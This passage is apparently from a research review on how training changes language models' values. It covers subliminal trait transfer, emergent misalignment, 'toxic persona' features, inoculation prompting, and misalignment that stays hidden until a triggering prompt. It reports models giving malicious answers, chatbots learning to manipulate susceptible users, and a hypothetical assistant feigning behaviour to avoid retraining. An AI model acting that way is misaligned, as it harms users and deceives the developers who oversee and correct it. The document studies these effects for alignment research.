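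Sutradhar and Roger used the lens to check whether their model secretly registered the facts in its slot as false. They counted how often words such as "false" and "incorrect" surfaced in its middle layers. In the original model, these words surfaced much more often with a false fact in the prompt than with none. In the trained model, they surfaced about as often for false facts as for true ones. This is some evidence that the model wasn't just pretending to believe the false facts, but the lens is an approximation and they searched only for certain words, so they could have missed doubt in another form.

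The lens could also help to explain why written reasoning leaves things out. A planted hint might change a model's answer without being mentioned in the reasoning. If the lens shows words connected with the hint in the middle layers while the model reasons, the model could probably have reported the hint but left it out. If it doesn't, the hint may have changed the answer without the model being able to report it, as the crowded stop might change the commuter's expectations without her noticing the crowd.

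## Value change in trained agents and how to model it

Training can change what a model favours in every later conversation, whereas a planted hint affects a single answer. Here, saying that a model values something means only that its answers and choices consistently favour it.

Developers usually change a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of material. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply example answers, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable. Either way, each step has the form

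θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ is the list of weights, L measures how badly the model is doing on the task, ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. No term in the formula depends on whether the model has considered the change or would endorse it.

However, L depends on the probability the model assigns to the answer, which depends on the text before it. An instruction or a passage of reasoning could therefore affect what the model learns from an example. There is good evidence that models can acquire values without being given reasons for them, and that what they are told during training affects what they learn.

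### A preference learned from numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a striking case in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest without showing it the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" more often than it did before fine-tuning.

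Cloud and colleagues found this reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In an open-weight Qwen model they found it for only four animals: cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. The student can't have weighed reasons to prefer cats, because the lists contained none.

They also proved a theorem about when such transfer should happen. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output will now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how much each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

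Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. So the student moves towards the teacher or at right angles to it, whatever the input is about.

For example, suppose the teacher and student each have two weights and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both start at (1, 1), and training moves the teacher to (1.2, 1.1). On the input (1, −1), the teacher outputs 0.1 and the student outputs 0. With η = 0.5, the student's next step moves it to (1.05, 0.95). Its second weight is now further from the teacher's, but the overall distance between their weights has fallen from 0.224 to 0.212.

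The shared start matters because two large networks can do the same job with very different weights. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, copying the teacher's outputs won't necessarily move it in the direction Δ. Madl (2026) points out in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that the theorem also doesn't determine how much of a trait the student will acquire.

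Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, tested the condition in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones left out of its training. The student learned to match the spare outputs using only random noise as input, yet it identified 54% of digits correctly, compared with 10% by chance. When the researchers trained the teacher in larger steps, so that it drifted further from the shared start, the teacher still identified 95% correctly but the student's accuracy fell to chance.

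### When the preference doesn't transfer

Language models often fail to pick up the trait. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, and none for dolphins in the Qwen model. Most of their experiments used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Transfer was strongest for additions of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. That may be right for these language models, but it can't explain every case, because Chauhan and Shah trained all of their student's weights and the trait still transferred.

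The preference also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one experiment, a student learned from a wolf-loving teacher while its system prompt identified it as Qwen. After training, it mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals with the same prompt, but in 13% without any system prompt, not far above the 9% the researchers give for the model before training. A preference this tied to one setting is more like Ben's turn towards the closed bridge than like Bill's love of music.

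Shared starting weights aren't always necessary either. Madl trained students to match a teacher's word probabilities after removing a particular company's name from the training signal. The students still came to give that name an average probability of 0.40 in new contexts, and the effect appeared whether or not the models had started from the same weights. A language model uses overlapping patterns to produce related words, so making some of them more likely can make the others more likely too.

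Removing the most suspicious outputs doesn't reliably remove the trait. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) banned whichever character most clearly revealed a teacher's trait, and a new revealing character appeared in 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and output format. But their widest ban cut what a student learned to about a quarter, so filtering can help even when traces remain.

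### Bad advice that spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes advocated enslaving humans. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this did not happen when the training code was secure, or when users in the training data had asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

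Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reproduced emergent misalignment in four open-weight models. They trained the models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked eight unrelated questions thirty times each. Another language model judged 17% to 35% of the answers to be both coherent and misaligned, compared with at most 0.5% after training on good advice.

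*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why training on flawed code can make a model recommend slavery. The study compared GPT-4o's activations before and after training on bad advice, and found a pattern, labelled a "toxic persona", that became more active in every misaligned model examined. Adding the pattern to the original GPT-4o made it malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. In one of Vetter and colleagues' models, strengthening a single similar pattern made 62% of answers misaligned, more than any of their fine-tuning had achieved. Randomly chosen patterns had almost no effect.

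On this explanation, the model had already learned how a malicious character talks from the text it was first trained on. Training on bad advice strengthens that character, because such a character would give that advice. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some support for this. They could use a model's activations before narrow training to predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards.

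Training a model on stories about villains doesn't seem to be enough to misalign it, though. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful patterns, and many of the results were stories about domination and cruelty. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably produce misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from them did. Either the question-and-answer format or the language model's phrasing must matter.

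Reinforcement learning produced the same effect in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The grader gave the model only a score, with no bad examples to imitate or arguments for being bad. A "bad boy" persona appeared in some of the resulting models' chains of thought. A model can therefore sometimes describe its new character, but this doesn't show that it adopted that character through reasoning, since the rewards would have strengthened anything that led to high-scoring answers.

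### Explaining the bad behaviour away

The harmless result with "educational" code suggests that training on the same answers can have different effects depending on what comes before them. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a technique in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model would learn both habits. When the researchers began every training example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and removed it for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

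The same approach also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training examples of insecure code. The model still learned to write insecure code, but it gave far fewer malicious answers elsewhere. The instruction's meaning mattered, since one that described the flawed code worked but a similarly worded one that left out the flaws did not.

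They suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. In one test, they taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these invented facts worked as inoculations only after the model had learned the facts.

What the model is told during training can therefore change the values it ends up with. But this falls short of reflection, because the model didn't have to write any reasoning about the instruction or agree that the lesson should stay narrow. Its prior knowledge of what "malicious" means changed how it learned, much as a child might take a cruel remark differently if told it was a line from a play.

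Inoculation also hides some of the bad behaviour instead of preventing it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculated models could become malicious again when a prompt resembled the one used in training. Even a prompt with the opposite meaning could trigger this. The "educational" models could also become malicious when the questions mentioned education.

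Misalignment was less common when the training examples included written reasoning, though it didn't vanish. Of these experiments, this comparison comes closest to testing whether reasoning during training affects what a model learns. But adding reasoning also makes the examples longer and changes their style, so it isn't clear that the reasons themselves helped.

The same problem affects attempts to remove misalignment. Wang and colleagues reported that training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that the misalignment could survive training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations and reappear when they asked the model to answer as a Python string, so a developer who asked only ordinary questions would think the model had recovered.

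### When a model's values settle

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied when a model's views on contested subjects change during ordinary training. They asked the model 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion at many points in training, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect, often very early. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the neutral share of its answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca, a set of artificial tasks, instead raised the supportive share by 15 points. People use these collections mainly to teach models to follow instructions, but 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the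 Alpaca ones were supportive, and the models learned these leanings.

Developers then usually show the model pairs of answers and train it to favour the one that people prefer. Bhatia and colleagues report that training on two standard collections of these pairs changed the models' values very little, because the two answers in a pair usually took the same side. This somewhat understates the change, since one method made answers about climate change 27 points more supportive.

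To test their explanation, they made 9,453 pairs in which the answers took opposite sides, and trained on them with two methods, DPO and PPO. DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points when the preferred answers were supportive. PPO barely changed it, probably because it penalizes straying from the starting model. The earlier values persisted because the developers' training method protected them, so the model need not have been committed to them.

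The answers in this study are stated opinions. A model's stated opinions on an issue and its behavior can shift by different amounts, as the experiments with long conversations showed.

### What reasoning does to the values a model expresses

Reasoning at the time of answering can also change which values a model expresses. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored models on ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Turning on the chain of thought moved all ten scores slightly. Hedonism rose by 0.056 and achievement by 0.047, while power fell by 0.014. Models trained to follow instructions moved towards the human average, and models without that training moved less consistently.

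The chain of thought also made models 10% to 14% less responsive to economic pressure, social norms and hierarchy in the prompt, but 13% more responsive to risk. So the reasoning changes the view the model gives. The change isn't necessarily an improvement, and it may not last, since the weights stay the same. It might become permanent if developers later trained the model on its reasoned answers.

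Other models' reasons can have a much larger effect. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, had pairs of models assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit and read each other's explanations when they disagreed. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3% of disputes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 28% to 41%. Some of these changes were probably conformity, because speaking order strongly affected the verdicts of GPT-4.1 and Gemini in a separate test.

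In *Value Systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo proposes that values may also change by becoming more coherent, as an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, a person who cares separately about honesty, kindness and keeping promises might come to see them all as ways of promoting welfare. She might then be willing to lie whenever a lie did more good. Ngo compares this with the way a new scientific theory absorbs an old one.

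An agent might systematize its values by reflecting on them, or training might favour a simple internal rule that covers many rewarded actions. Ngo proposes this as a hypothesis. Emergent misalignment partly fits it, because training on narrow examples produces a broad trait. But a model that stops being kind when someone mentions Python does not have one coherent value. If systematization happens in today's models, it seems to be incomplete.

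### Three models of an agent

Suppose developers tell an assistant to give honest opinions of people's essays, but train it on answers that flatter the writer. Three simple models of the assistant predict different later behavior.

In the standard model in decision theory, an agent's beliefs change but its values stay fixed. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected value, and learning changes only its estimates of what each action will lead to. An agent that values high scores will flatter as long as it expects to be rewarded for it, and will stop as soon as it learns that the scoring is over. An agent that values honesty will stay honest, unless it flatters temporarily to avoid further training.

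In another model, values change only through reflection. For example, the agent gives up honesty if it considers the case for flattery and accepts it. Rewards without reasons may change what the agent does, but not its values.

The third model has two parts, a learned tendency that training changes slowly and an explicit judgment that an instruction can change at once. The walker at the unplugged fence had a similar split between what he knew and when he flinched. Here the judgment also affects how fast the tendency changes. Let s be the assistant's learned tendency to flatter, and let an instruction add c to it. The chance that the assistant flatters is

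p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + c))

Each flattering example then changes the learned part:

s ← s + 0.5(1 − p)

The factor 1 − p comes from the usual training rule, which makes a larger change when the example is more surprising. Start with s at −3, so that the assistant flatters 5% of the time when it has no instruction. Suppose (all these numbers are invented) that "always flatter" adds 6 and "never flatter" subtracts 2. After ten examples, the results are:

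| Instruction during training | Flattery with the instruction | Flattery once it is gone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 63% |
| "Always flatter" | 96% | 6% |
| "Never flatter" | 38% | 82% |

If the assistant is instructed to flatter while it is trained on flattering examples, it stays almost as honest as before. This is the inoculation effect. Instructing it not to flatter makes the damage worse, because each flattering example is then more surprising. That instruction also partly hides the damage for as long as it is in place.

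Reinforcement learning works differently, because the grader can reward only flattery that the assistant itself produces. The average change in s is then proportional to p(1 − p). An assistant told never to flatter starts with p below 1%, so, at least at first, its tendency to flatter grows at about a seventh of the speed it would without the instruction.

### How the three models fare

Subliminal learning is hard to reconcile with the purely reflective model, since lists of numbers contain nothing for the student to reflect on. Even if the student reflected on the lists silently, it would have to find a reason in them to favour cats.

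A better defence of the fixed-value model is that a language model may only ever aim to write what the character it is playing would write, and that training on bad advice changes its belief about which character that is. This fits the evidence about personas and explains why an inoculating instruction helps. But a clear instruction to behave well should then correct that belief, and Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions opposite in meaning to the inoculation could trigger the bad behaviour.

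The two-part model does best, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues offer some independent support for it. They looked for the least intensive way to shift each of the ten values in two small language models. A prompt was enough for six values in one and seven in the other, while the value "power" needed further training in both. But the model in the table represents the learned tendency as a single number, so it can't explain why the same assistant is harmless in most conversations and malicious when asked for a Python string. A better version would let training produce different tendencies for different contexts.

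Reflection can still change an agent's slow values indirectly. An agent that decides its flattery is wrong could ask for different training, or choose tasks that give it better examples, as Bill chose to go to concerts.

### Learning what people want while they change

A system that learns people's preferences also needs a model of how those preferences change. The usual mathematical framework gives a person one fixed reward function, which scores how well things are going for her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) presents a framework in which this function can change over time, including as a result of the system's own actions.

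A system could then judge its success by adding up either of these over time:

Σ Rₜ(aₜ)  or  Σ R₀(aₜ)

Here aₜ is the system's action at time t, Rₜ is the person's reward function at that time, and R₀ is their initial reward function. Bill rated an evening at home as 6 and an evening at the symphony as 3, but would rate the symphony as 9 if he came to love it. The first sum uses his current ratings, so changing Bill gains 3 points an evening once he has changed. Because the second sum keeps his original ratings, the same change loses 3 points an evening forever, and the system would never suggest a concert.

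A system that uses the first sum treats every observed change as endorsed, including Bill's new love of music, Elsa's devotion to her cult and a compulsion to watch videos. The sum also rewards the system for causing such changes, because people who are easy to please give higher scores. Later in 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The chatbots learned to manipulate the users who responded well to it, even when these were only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with the rest.

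Suppose instead that a system counts a change only when the person can state her reasons for it. It would miss the change in the woman who came to love the cello from her colleague's radio, and in Emily when it dawned on her that she should leave her doctorate. It would also accept some changes it shouldn't. Many people in the Swedish surveys gave good arguments for answers they had never chosen, and after her seminars Elsa could explain at length why jazz was superior. If the system also generates text, it can supply the reasons itself, as the slanted writing assistants did.

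Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining success when preferences change and found that each either risked encouraging unwanted influence or was too cautious. This suggests that no simple formula will work.

The two-part model at least suggests what a system should record. It could keep separate estimates of what people do and what they say they want when they think about it, along with a record of what it showed them in between. If Finley watches more jazz videos every week but says they would rather see their friends, the system shouldn't count the viewing as a new value. If Finley's words and habits have both moved towards jazz, the system still needs to determine how much of the change it caused.

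A recommender system could find out whether it changes users' tastes by recommending jazz to some users and not to others, chosen at random. Suppose that a year later 30% of the first group say they love jazz, compared with 10% of the second. The recommendations then raised the share by about 20 percentage points. This comparison doesn't identify which users changed because of the recommendations, or whether those users are glad they did. The system could tell everyone in the first group what it had been doing, stop for a month, and then let them choose whether it should start again.
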